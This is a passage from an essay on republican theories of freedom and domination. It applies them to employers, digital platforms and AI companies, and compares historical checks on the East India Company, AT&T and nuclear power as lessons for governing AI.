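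| | Private owner | Regulated service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of losing water on a friendly day | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of losing water on a hostile day | 50% | 1% |
| Share of days that are hostile | 2% | 2% |
| Overall chance of losing water | 1% | 1% |

The overall chance comes from weighting each kind of day by how common it is:

P(no water) = P(hostile) × P(no water | hostile) + P(friendly) × P(no water | friendly).

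For the owner this is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0, or 1%, the same as for the regulated service. Berlin would count only the owner's cut-offs as interference, since nobody decides that a pipe should burst, but the households go without water either way. Anyone who cares only about the overall figure should be indifferent between the villages.

Republicans are not indifferent, though they do take probability into account. Lovett and Pettit want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible in each scenario, however unlikely the scenario is. They therefore compare the figures for hostile days, 50% and 1%, without discounting the difference because hostile days are rare. Laborde gives probability a larger role in *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024). She argues that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference, and that whether they count as free can sometimes depend on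 how likely they are warranted in believing that interference is.

It makes practical sense to look at the hostile days separately, because the 2% depends on the owner's moods, which the villagers can neither check nor control. The owner's heir may have different moods. The moods may also depend on what the villagers do. If the owner turns hostile whenever a household complains in public, a household that never complains will always have water, and its record will look excellent. Carter and Kramer answer that they measure the combinations of actions open to a person, and the household has lost the combination "complain and keep the water".

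So their theory can account for most of what is wrong with the owner if the probabilities are accurate. Villagers usually don't have accurate probabilities, which makes "do not let anyone hold this power unchecked" a better rule for designing institutions than "let someone hold it if they are unlikely to use it". But if the private owner's overall figure were 0.1% and the regulated service failed on 5% of days, most people would sensibly prefer the owner, even though the first rule forbids it. Pettit accepts that non-interference has some value, and his example of where it matters is a choice between two regimes that do equally well on domination. A family with no water one day in twenty would probably give non-interference more weight than this example does.

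### Could any crowd be a master?

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible, however good the institutions are. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could together. If one is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the kind ones. If the eager master becomes kind too, the slave is safer, but he would still be wise to stay on good terms with all three. The only change is in one master's wishes, and on Pettit's theory a master's good wishes cannot make a slave free.

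Simpson then describes a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. In the first version, an angry Brahmin is looking for others to join an attack, and the Dalit is at the bystanders' mercy. In the second, every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system, and the Dalit draws water without thinking of danger. The villagers could still overpower him if they changed their minds. If goodwill does not free the slave, Simpson sees no reason why it should free the Dalit, or anyone else who lives among people who could gang up on them.

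Pettit cannot easily reply that a group has no power until it has formed, because he relies on unorganised citizens to control the state, and no citizen can overthrow a government alone. Simpson argues that if unorganised citizens count as having the power to resist the state, they also have the power to crush any individual, and if they do not, the state is unchecked. Gregory treats these as two separate problems, majority domination and state domination.

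Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and suppose that two of them want to. They still cannot act together unless each knows what the other wants and they share some idea of where and when to meet. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is also risky in a decent society. Until these conditions hold, the two are only a potential team. Domination requires a capable team, which could act as things stand if its members wished to. White customers in a café in the segregated American South were a capable team. Each knew that the rest would help if one of them ordered a Black customer to leave, so they dominated that customer even when nobody gave the order.

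Pettit now makes the point by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. In the café, it is possible *for* an existing group to interfere, while in the park it is only possible *that* a group able to interfere will form. Both possibilities warrant concern in proportion to their likelihood, but only the person in the café is already under another's power.

Pettit applies the same idea to the people as a whole. In his view, they are a team with ready-made plans for a few purposes, such as voting, suing officials and backing protesters when a government breaks the constitution, but they have no plan for persecuting a particular citizen. He compares them to drivers, who can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but are not thereby able to attack cyclists together. The philosopher Niko Kolodny had objected that the people could persecute someone by ceasing to check the state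 and letting it do the persecuting. Pettit replies that having a plan for checking the state does not give the people a plan for ceasing to check it.

The distinction defeats the claim that domination is everywhere. A theory of domination would be useless if it did not distinguish a stranger in an ordinary café from a slave. The distinction works less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit accept that a slave with three masters may have good reason for fear even if the masters have no shared plan, since they could easily make one. They attribute this fear to the probability that domination will begin. But the slave has to flatter three people who could settle his fate in one conversation, and that is much like the dependence that made the kindly master objectionable.

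Pettit's reply about the people is also inadequate. Citizens can stop checking a government without planning to, because they can all lose interest separately. And a majority that wants to use the state against a minority can coordinate through elections. After Reconstruction, elected politicians in the American South used the law to take the vote from most Black citizens. Courts and a constitution may block such a majority, but then the minority's freedom depends on judges and voters being willing to uphold them.

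Simpson concludes that freedom partly depends on other people's civic virtue, and a weaker form of this conclusion holds despite the reply. The jogger is safe partly because a would-be attacker expects the neighbours to be horrified, and that reaction depends on their character. Pettit himself says that law cannot protect anyone unless citizens are brave and cooperative enough to use it. His theory still improves on trusting the powerful, because a citizen with legal rights is in danger only if many people fail to act virtuously at once, whereas a slave's safety depends on one man staying kind.

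### Power or rank?

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to critics of his book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2025) calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of two other concerns. The first is a wish for protection against invasion of one's body or property, and the second is an objection to social hierarchy. Kolodny thinks the second explains what is wrong with having a kindly master, since the slave ranks below another human being even if he is in no danger.

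Kolodny traces inferiority to differences in power, authority or unearned regard. Such differences are less objectionable if they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. A football captain can give orders during a match without becoming anyone's superior outside it. Kolodny also finds inferiority where nobody has power to interfere. He imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on Black people. Both punishments deter equally well, so everyone is equally safe, but the law is still an insult to Black citizens. Pettit's definition of domination does not obviously cover this wrong.

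Pettit replies that if rank were the whole problem, goodwill could solve it. On his reading of Kolodny, power makes someone an inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it or the weaker party submits to it. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If the law gave Torvald power over Nora but he regretted it and never used it, and she refused to defer to him, neither would rank above the other. Nora would still depend on Torvald's continued goodwill. Pettit adds that this approach puts part of the burden on the victims, who can be at fault for remaining submissive.

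Unequal rank and subjection to someone's power to interfere are separate wrongs, and neither reduces to the other. The unequal assault law involves rank without a power to interfere. The neighbour who could secretly have someone deported has that power but no higher rank, because nobody else knows about it. The kindly master has both, so his example cannot settle which wrong matters more.

Kolodny and Pettit differ most over organisations. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, so any complaint about inferiority to a state must be about the people who make its decisions. Pettit's theory applies directly to organisations such as states and technology companies. If a water company can cut off a town at will, Kolodny can object to the directors' position over the townspeople. Pettit can object to the company's power itself, because the town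 would be just as dependent on the company if all the directors were replaced.

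## When should a company's power be limited as a government's is?

A government that bans a columnist from every newspaper violates a basic right, but an editor who drops the same columnist usually does not. Liberals explain the difference mainly by pointing out that people can leave a company. The columnist can write for another paper and readers can buy that one, while leaving a country is hard and only puts a person under another government. A newspaper's owners also have some right to decide what it prints because they paid for it, whereas nobody owns the power to govern.

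These reasons support a presumption that companies need fewer limits than states, with exceptions such as the East India Company, which ruled territory. Ownership is also a weaker defence against regulation than it may seem. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, follows the political theorist Richard Bellamy in treating rights as something a political community achieves together. On this view, private property deserves protection because it keeps people out of one another's power, as when a farmer who owns land can eat without a landlord's permission. If owning a communications network gives someone power over millions of people, the same reasoning allows the state to restrict what the owner does with it. Because a legislature could abuse this reasoning to attack any owner it disliked, Hoeksema retains constitutional rights as a protection against majorities.

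### Government at work

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson challenged the presumption in the workplace, where most adults meet a company's power. In *Private Government* (2017), she asks readers to imagine a government that gives almost everyone a superior to obey, who can change orders at any time without notice. People cannot vote their superiors out and, except in a few narrow cases, cannot complain to a court. Anderson compares this government to a communist dictatorship and thinks most workers live under one like it during working hours. She calls a government "private" when the people under it have no say in how it rules them, so the term also covers an absolute monarchy.

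Anderson offers a historical explanation for why people accept from an employer what they would never accept from a state. Adam Smith and other early champions of free markets expected these markets to make many more people self-employed. In small workshops, the master usually worked beside the journeymen, so he had to endure any heat or pace of work that he imposed. Locke wanted lawmakers to live under their own laws for much the same reason. A skilled journeyman in the early United States could also expect to own a shop within a few years. Factories removed both protections, and the owner no longer did the same work as the employees and might not be in the building. In Anderson's view, later defenders of free markets kept using the old argument after the conditions it relied on had disappeared.

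In *Tanner lecture comment*, a reply to the lectures behind the book, the economist Tyler Cowen (2015) argued that an employer's power matters little if workers can easily leave. He cited a study of Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, which found that the company had no significant market power over workers in most regions, though it did in parts of the rural South and centre. Cowen thought that companies have to treat talented people well to attract them, and that businesses rarely sack anyone for their politics. He added that some apparently arbitrary dismissals protect other workers, for instance from a colleague who posts racist comments. He also doubted that worker ownership would bring more freedom, because the partners who owned old law firms and investment banks held one another to strict codes even outside work.

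Cowen conceded that many jobs are too hard to leave. Workers in the United States can lose their health insurance or immigration status along with their job, and he wanted the government to make both less dependent on employment. Competition for talent does little for a chronically ill worker or an immigrant on an employer's visa, even at a company that treats its staff well on average. Cowen's claim that abuse is rare is relevant to how burdensome a remedy should be, but it does not answer the republican complaint, which is that employers have this power whether or not they abuse it. Part of the dispute is factual, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* describes the evidence Anderson's critics would need in order to show that workers can simply quit or that reform would make firms less efficient.

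In *How Employers Rule Our Lives*, Balaji groups Anderson's reforms under exit, the rule of law, constitutional rights and voice. He objects that Anderson copies the liberal state without asking how the state supports hierarchy. Economists have argued most about voice, such as the right of workers in many German companies to elect some of the board. Cowen cites a 2002 estimate that this cost companies about 26% of their value to shareholders. A later study by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining looked at firms where workers filled a third of the seats, and found more investment and no clear effect on profits.

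### Do digital companies dominate their users?

Some republicans now argue that platforms and AI developers dominate people in Pettit's sense. Hans de Zwart, in *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*, describes giving up Google's services in 2014. He was worse off by most measures, since he had to maintain his own photo album and news reader, could no longer find old emails easily and was probably easier to hack. But he felt freer, because Google's terms had been take-it-or-leave-it and had let the company stop providing its services at any time.

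Leaving a platform gets harder as other people come to rely on it. De Zwart once waited alone at a gym for a basketball game that had been cancelled on WhatsApp. This was an inconvenience, and he admits he is uncomfortable comparing such dependence with serfdom. He has stronger evidence that a platform could influence elections without anyone noticing. During the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote, and its researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes. A company could show such a message only to people likely to support its favourite candidates.

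Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses republican liberty as a guide for governing AI. He argues that opting out of the data collection behind targeted advertising would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even at work. People who did so would still live under politicians and laws that others had chosen partly because of their feeds. He also describes how OpenAI blocked Victor Miller's access to ChatGPT after Miller used it to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton allows that the decision may have been reasonable, but a company made it, and voters could not hold that company to account.

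AI can also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm has no will of its own and is never hungry or proud, so it may treat people less arbitrarily than an official would. Their conditions are that the people's representatives put the system in place and that citizens can contest its decisions.

Hoeksema argues that a right to leave and a click on "I agree" are not enough. Platforms design the consent screens, and people get used to clicking without reading. Someone who leaves may become just as dependent on another of the few similar companies. Even people who avoid them all use public services that run on their technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many European governments built contact-tracing apps on a system from Apple and Google.

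Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is Hoeksema's main example of one person's will shaping a platform. Musk dismissed about half the staff, restored banned accounts and briefly suspended several journalists. He also polled users, who influenced him only because he chose to ask them. After 57.5% of more than 17 million votes favoured his resignation as head of the company, he eventually stepped down as chief executive but remained the owner.

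People who don't use a company's technology themselves may have the least choice about its power over them. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) looks at AI systems that help allocate health care, loans, benefits and justice. A patient wrongly denied treatment because of such a system may be unable to work and so lose many other opportunities. Maas argues that developers and the organisations using their systems hold arbitrary power over people in this position. Explaining the decisions would not remove that power, since a dictator can also explain exactly when and why he will interfere. Inviting patients to help design the system would not be enough unless the law let them make developers act on what they said. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, traces the problem to who makes the decisions, the technical limits of AI systems and wider social structures that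 favour developers.

The developer's share of this power depends on the hospital. Doctors who understand the system and can overrule it hold most of the power. But if the hospital can neither inspect the system nor work without it, the developer could issue an update that changes who gets treated. A harmful error that nobody foresaw is not domination by Pettit's definition, which requires a power that someone can use at will.

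### Whose complaint is it?

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) doubt that individual users have much to complain about when companies use AI to analyse their data and steer their behaviour, as in targeted advertising and news feeds. Users and companies generate much of this data together, so neither has an obvious right to sole control of it. One person's data is nearly worthless on its own. Benn and Lazar compare it to a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle that exists in many copies and takes great skill and expense to assemble. Free email may be a fair exchange for one person's data. Targeted advertising also rarely changes any particular person's mind.

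Facebook's message in 2010 produced about one extra vote for every 180 people who saw it, which is trivial for each of them but could decide a close election. Benn and Lazar call such influence "stochastic manipulation" when it exploits people's weaknesses, because it has a small chance of working on each person but a large effect on the group. They conclude that the real problem is legitimacy, because a few companies have gained power over whole populations that individual users cannot authorise by clicking "I agree". The introduction to *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) similarly argues that theories of legitimacy cannot be only about states when unelected corporations hold so much power.

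This is a good reply to Hamilton when each person loses little, as with most advertisements. It does not work for Maas's patients, because a single treatment decision can ruin someone's life. Patients therefore need a personal right of appeal, while a news feed's influence requires a public decision about what the company may do.

### Four tests and three companies

Four tests recur in these arguments: how hard it is to leave, how important the thing the company controls is, whether people can contest its decisions, and who else depends on the service. They have to be taken together. Someone who quits an online game may lose ten years of progress, but a game is relatively unimportant. A baker sells something vital, but customers can go to another baker. Cowen's reply works well in both cases. It fails when an important service is hard to leave, and it never applied to people who did not choose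 the service. If the people affected also have no effective way to contest the company's decisions, its power over them is a political matter.

There is no exact point at which a company's power calls for the same limits as a government's. Hoeksema discusses the philosopher Christopher McCammon's proposal that a power counts as domination only if people would be much worse off refusing to cooperate than cooperating. A sweet shop doesn't have this power over a customer it turns away, but a drug dealer can use an addict's need to get almost anything from them. Hoeksema prefers to count small powers too, because many of them can add up to serious dependence even if none is worth complaining about on its own.

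The table applies the tests to three imaginary companies.

| Test | Consumer chatbot | Cloud provider hosting a hospital's systems | Company whose AI defends a state's networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of leaving | Usually low | High, since moving the records could take months | Very high if a change of supplier leaves the networks exposed |
| Importance | Depends on the use | Medical treatment | The state's ability to function |
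| Ability to contest | Mostly complaints to the company | The hospital can sue, but patients have little say | A powerful state can compel the company, but citizens may not know what it does |
| Who else depends on it | Few people directly, but voters in general if it sways opinion | Every patient | Everyone in the country |

Most people can switch chatbots in a few minutes, so consumer law can deal with most of their complaints. Elections are an exception because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could affect the result by describing one candidate slightly more warmly than another, even if it had little effect on any one user. That risk would justify rules on how the chatbot handles elections, with outsiders testing whether it follows them, but not public control over its price or humour.

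The hospital is a stronger case even though it has a contract and lawyers. Suppose the provider suspends the hospital's account on a Friday over a billing dispute. A court may award the hospital damages a year later, but that will not help a patient whose surgeon cannot see the records on Saturday. The provider should therefore have to keep the service running until a neutral body has heard the dispute. The hospital could also reduce the provider's power by keeping a usable copy of its records elsewhere.

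The company defending a state's networks has the most political power of the three, although its customer is the state. A large country can threaten the company with prosecution or take over its local operations. A small country that buys protection from abroad has much less leverage, because the engineers and computers are outside its jurisdiction. In either country, the officials who should regulate the company depend on it for their security. Madison warned against this kind of dependence between branches of government. The state and the company may also cooperate too closely, for example by using a system that monitors networks for intruders to monitor journalists. Citizens then need protection against both, partly through a parliament and courts that can examine secret contracts.

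### Choosing a remedy

A company with political power does not have to copy a government's institutions. Hoeksema rejects treating platforms as a kind of state, because they have commercial interests and no democratic culture, and wants democratic states to control them instead. The main options for limiting a company's power are regulating it, taking it into public ownership, giving its users a voice and breaking it up.

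Regulation can require companies to give notice, explain their decisions, allow appeals and continue service during a dispute. Its main difficulty is keeping up with companies that operate in many countries at once and change their products faster than legislatures can respond. Hamilton therefore wants supranational bodies like the European Union to hold these companies accountable. A state that relies on a company for its defence may also be afraid to enforce the rules.

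Public ownership would put a service under the control of people voters can remove, but it could make an already powerful state much stronger. Benn and Lazar think giving national governments the tech companies' access to people's digital lives would be even worse than leaving it with the companies. Hoeksema explores a "digital commons" that its users would own and govern together. The users would still have to raise the money for chips and data centres.

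Giving users a voice is hard because each of them has little reason to take part. In 2012 Facebook asked its users to vote on changes that included abolishing such votes. About 88% of the roughly 668,000 voters opposed the changes, but the result would have bound the company only if 30% of its roughly one billion users had voted, and Facebook went ahead. Giving a cloud provider's customers a vote would also leave out the patients of a hospital that uses the provider, because they are not its customers.

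Breaking up a company gives its customers more alternatives, but it can make common standards harder to maintain. Benn and Lazar fear that smaller platforms would compete by lowering their standards, and suspect that break-ups would make the other problems they describe harder to solve. A break-up also might not help people who never chose the company. If a hospital moved its records to a provider a tenth of the size, a billing dispute could still cut off its surgeons' access to those records.

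## How were earlier powerful companies and technologies checked?

Governments have tried to check powerful companies through regulation, public ownership and break-ups. Britain began to regulate the East India Company in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858. The United States took 71 years from its first settlement with the telephone company AT&T to separate the local lines from the rest of the business. The American government at first owned the whole nuclear energy industry and later let companies in.

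### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 as a trading firm. The Company built up an army and defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, and in 1765 the emperor gave it the right to tax Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It kept collecting taxes during a famine that began in 1769 and killed a large share of Bengal's people.

Parliament acted when the Company ran out of money. The Company could no longer make its yearly payment of £400,000 to the government, and in 1772 it asked for a loan of well over £1 million. The Regulating Act of 1773 was one of the conditions of the loan. The Act put Bengal under a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors who could outvote him. It also created a Supreme Court in Calcutta with British judges and banned the Company's officials from accepting presents from Indians.

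Three of the councillors opposed Hastings and outvoted him at first. In 1775 a Bengali official named Nandakumar told them that Hastings had taken bribes. Within weeks Nandakumar was jailed on an unrelated charge of forgery, and he was hanged after a trial in the new Supreme Court. Historians disagree about whether Hastings was involved in the prosecution, but it probably discouraged other witnesses. One of the three councillors died in 1776, and from then on Hastings could win with his casting vote.

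London also received less information. In a speech to Parliament in 1783, the politician Edmund Burke said that six provincial councils once had to record their reasons and dissents, so that a diligent reader in London could judge their work. In 1781 Hastings replaced them with a committee in Calcutta, whose instructions exempted members from recording dissents.

Burke was defending a bill by Charles James Fox to hand the government of the Company's territories to commissioners chosen by Parliament. Opponents objected that the Company had paid for its charter. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke fully accepted that the Company had bought the right to shut other Britons out of half the world's trade, to command sixty thousand soldiers and to rule thirty million people. But he denied that this settled the matter, because the Company's charter created power, whereas Magna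 Carta restrained it. He argued that nobody has a natural right to rule others or to exclude them from a trade, so anyone who holds such a privilege must use it for the benefit of the people ruled or excluded. The privilege is "in the strictest sense a trust", and a trustee has to account for it and can lose it. The Company had to account to Parliament, which had granted the power and, Burke said, had sold its authority but kept its control.

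Burke thought Parliament should take back the Company's power only if the matter was important and the abuse was great, habitual and incurable under the Company's existing constitution. A republican like Pettit would object much sooner, since the people of Bengal were at the Company's mercy however well it behaved. Burke's argument is also harder to apply to an AI company, which has no charter, though it does rely on legal privileges such as patents and limited liability.

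Burke saw that the motive for reform was weak, because reformers would anger people "able to return kindness or to resent injury" to save people who could not even thank them. The bill passed the Commons, but the Lords rejected it after George III let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for it as an enemy. Many people feared that Fox's friends would control the Company's lucrative jobs and use them to dominate British politics.

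The new prime minister, William Pitt, got round this fear in the India Act of 1784 by dividing power over the Company between ministers and its directors. A Board of Control, which included senior ministers, would "superintend, direct and control" the Company's civil, military and tax affairs and could rewrite the directors' orders to India. The directors kept control of the trade and most of the appointments. Ministers had a lasting reason to use the Board, because they would have to pay for a failed war or a bankrupt Company.

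The Board had real power over the Company in London but much less in India. Parliament had declared in the Act that schemes of conquest were repugnant to the nation's wish, honour and policy. But letters took about half a year each way, so a governor-general could finish a war before the Board knew it had started, and the Company conquered much of India over the next few decades. Parliament had more success when it changed the terms of the Company's charter at renewal. It ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857 the Crown took over the government of India from the Company, though Indians had no power to remove either ruler.

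Burke meanwhile tried to hold Hastings personally accountable. He had help from Philip Francis, one of the hostile councillors, who had come home after Hastings wounded him in a duel. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787 for extortion and corruption, among other charges. The trial before the House of Lords opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, with fewer than 150 days of hearings in seven years. The Lords applied strict rules of evidence, most of the witnesses were in India, and a war with France had drawn public attention away. Only 29 lords voted on the verdict, and they acquitted Hastings on every charge. The case cost him about £70,000 in legal fees, which may have made later governors more careful, but the Company then gave him a pension. He had left office before the trial began, so even a conviction would have come too late to restrain him.

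### AT&T

Alexander Graham Bell's patents gave his company nearly all American telephones until the patents expired in 1894. Thousands of independent companies then opened, many in towns that Bell had never wired, and by 1907 Bell's parent company, AT&T, had only about half of the country's telephones. As Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* explains, hundreds of towns had two systems whose customers could not call each other. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, wanted a single network, so he began buying the independents and refused to connect many of those that remained.

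In 1913 AT&T faced an antitrust case and a postmaster general who wanted the government to own the telephones. That December Nathan Kingsbury, one of its vice-presidents, promised the attorney general in a letter that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies if federal regulators objected, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. President Woodrow Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, called it "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered.

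AT&T gave up little by making these promises. Customers of independent companies could make long-distance calls only between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, for an extra ten cents, and the whole call had to run over Bell's wires. The attorney general loosened the limit on purchases in 1914. From 1917, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephone connections to other independents. Bell and the independents used this rule to swap territory until each had towns to itself. Congress dropped the limit in 1921, and federal regulators had approved 271 of 274 purchases by 1934. According to Broadband Breakfast, Bell had 83% of telephones and 98% of long-distance wire in 1939.

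Ajit Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, argued that the settlement protected competitors instead of competition. He concluded that governments should not try to manage competition and should be wary of companies offering commitments. The history supports his warning about commitments better than his case against intervention. AT&T was already buying its rivals before it promised anything, and a strict duty to connect every caller would have given Americans a single network while leaving separate companies to run it. The independent companies might have enforced the settlement, but they no longer wanted to because the swaps gave them monopolies too.

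In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, for radar, codes and running a nuclear weapons laboratory, and with its support AT&T had the case frozen during the Korean War. The secretary of defense later wrote that a split would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation", and the attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". Under the resulting decree of 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked.

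Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on those Bell patents. Inventors who build on a patent have to cite it even when the licence is free, so later citations give a rough count of the inventions that follow from it. The researchers compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical class that had attracted as many citations before the lawsuit. Their 2017 working paper matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others.

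Citations to Bell's patents and to the matched patents moved together from 1949 to 1954. Citations to Bell's patents rose above the others in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, the decree raised other companies' citations to Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting an independent American semiconductor industry get started. The measure is noisy because patent examiners add some of the citations, and the result depends on the assumption that, without the decree, citations to the two groups would have kept moving together.

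All of the increase came from outside telecommunications, the industry that the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so someone who used Bell's patents to design a better telephone could not sell it to Bell's customers. There was no such barrier to selling a better hearing aid. Open-weight AI models may similarly help a start-up much less if the dominant companies also control the phones and office software through which it would have to reach its customers.

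The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, after long-distance and equipment companies had complained for years that Bell was shutting them out of its local networks. The Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". Baxter was a law professor who believed that a regulated monopoly has an incentive to take over neighboring unregulated markets. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local companies, which became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984. The new firms had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

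Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimated that the break-up raised American patenting in telecommunications by 19%, with a wide margin of error (7% to 31%), compared with similar technologies in which Bell was not active. Patenting by Bell and its successors fell by about 24%, but they produced as many top inventions as before. In 2005 one of the seven successor firms, by then called SBC, bought its former parent and took the AT&T name, though by then people could also get telephone service from cable and mobile companies.

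### Nuclear energy

Congress acted much faster on nuclear energy. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, it created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it. Scientists had campaigned against military control of the technology, and nearly everyone in Washington wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union.

Companies could not build their own power reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them apply for licences. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the Act required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. An official who delayed a reactor over doubts about its cooling system was therefore also delaying the programme by which Congress judged the agency. The mayor of Monroeville had a similar conflict of interest, because he judged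 motorists whose fines helped fund his village.

The AEC tried to separate regulation from development internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. During the 1960s critics attacked its standards on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants. In 1971 opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a federal court ruling that the AEC was not taking its environmental duties seriously. By then supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, because the public no longer trusted the existing one. President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974, as described in the official history of the split, *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, later part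 of the Department of Energy, took over development.

The NRC inherited many of the AEC's staff and habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. More recent critics say it is too cautious. It has a reason to be, because the public blames a safety regulator for an accident but rarely for a power station that nobody built. Separating regulation from promotion removed the bias towards promotion but may have created one towards caution. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

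### The plan for international ownership

American control did nothing to restrain other countries, or the United States itself. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. If no one but the authority were allowed to mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would not get far ahead of the rest.

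Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations that June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of scholars' lessons from this history, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviet government had reason to see it that way, since the American timetable would have required it to open up its territory and give up its own programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

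In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney drew a broader theory of security from the republican tradition. He argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. They have to avoid both at once, and the area over which they must do so grows with the reach of weapons. A city might have been large enough when people fought with spears, but nuclear missiles can cross the world in under an hour. Deudney's model is the founding of the United States, whose member states feared both war with one another and a central despot. He concludes that political liberty will not survive unless countries now form a union of mutual restraint.

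In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Campbell Craig contrasts this with a "Weberian" school, which holds that only a world state with real authority can prevent nuclear war. Its supporters can point out that states can easily leave agreements. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and each side had a strong motive to check the other. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and nobody could make it return. A world state could have forced it to, but its subjects would have nowhere to flee if it became a tyranny. Deudney at least takes this danger seriously, though his proposal depends on governments valuing the restraint on their rivals more than their own freedom of action.

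### Time, bottlenecks and dependence

| | East India Company | AT&T | American nuclear power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the problem | 1765: the Company gains the right to tax Bengal | 1907: Vail takes over and buys up rivals | 1954: one agency promotes and regulates private reactors |
| First attempt at a check | 1773 | 1913 | 1961 |
| Stronger check | 1784 | 1984 | 1974 |
| Who pushed for it | Ministers who might have to pay for the Company's failures | Shut-out competitors and a determined official | Critics, a court and eventually the industry's supporters |
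| Physical bottleneck | Bengal's land, half a year away from London | Local telephone lines, which AT&T owned | Nuclear fuel, which the state owned at first |

In all three cases the first attempt was too weak, and a stronger one did not come for about twenty years or much longer. AI companies release new leading models every few months, so a similar delay would span many generations of the technology. The nuclear case shows that a state can act within a year when it already owns a technology and is frightened of it. In that case the government had built the bomb itself, whereas private companies have developed most advanced AI.

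Bottlenecks made the biggest difference to what the state could enforce. AT&T could not move its local lines abroad, and a court could order it to connect a competitor and check whether it had done so. Nuclear power was also easy to locate. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes it as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials, which are unevenly distributed around the world. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, and they matter most while a company is training a model. Once the model is trained, anyone who obtains a copy can run it on much less hardware.

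AI companies most resemble AT&T in their relationship with the armed forces. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Department tried to protect AT&T in both antitrust lawsuits against the company because it needed the company's work. It succeeded in 1956, and AT&T continued to dominate the telephone equipment market for another 28 years.

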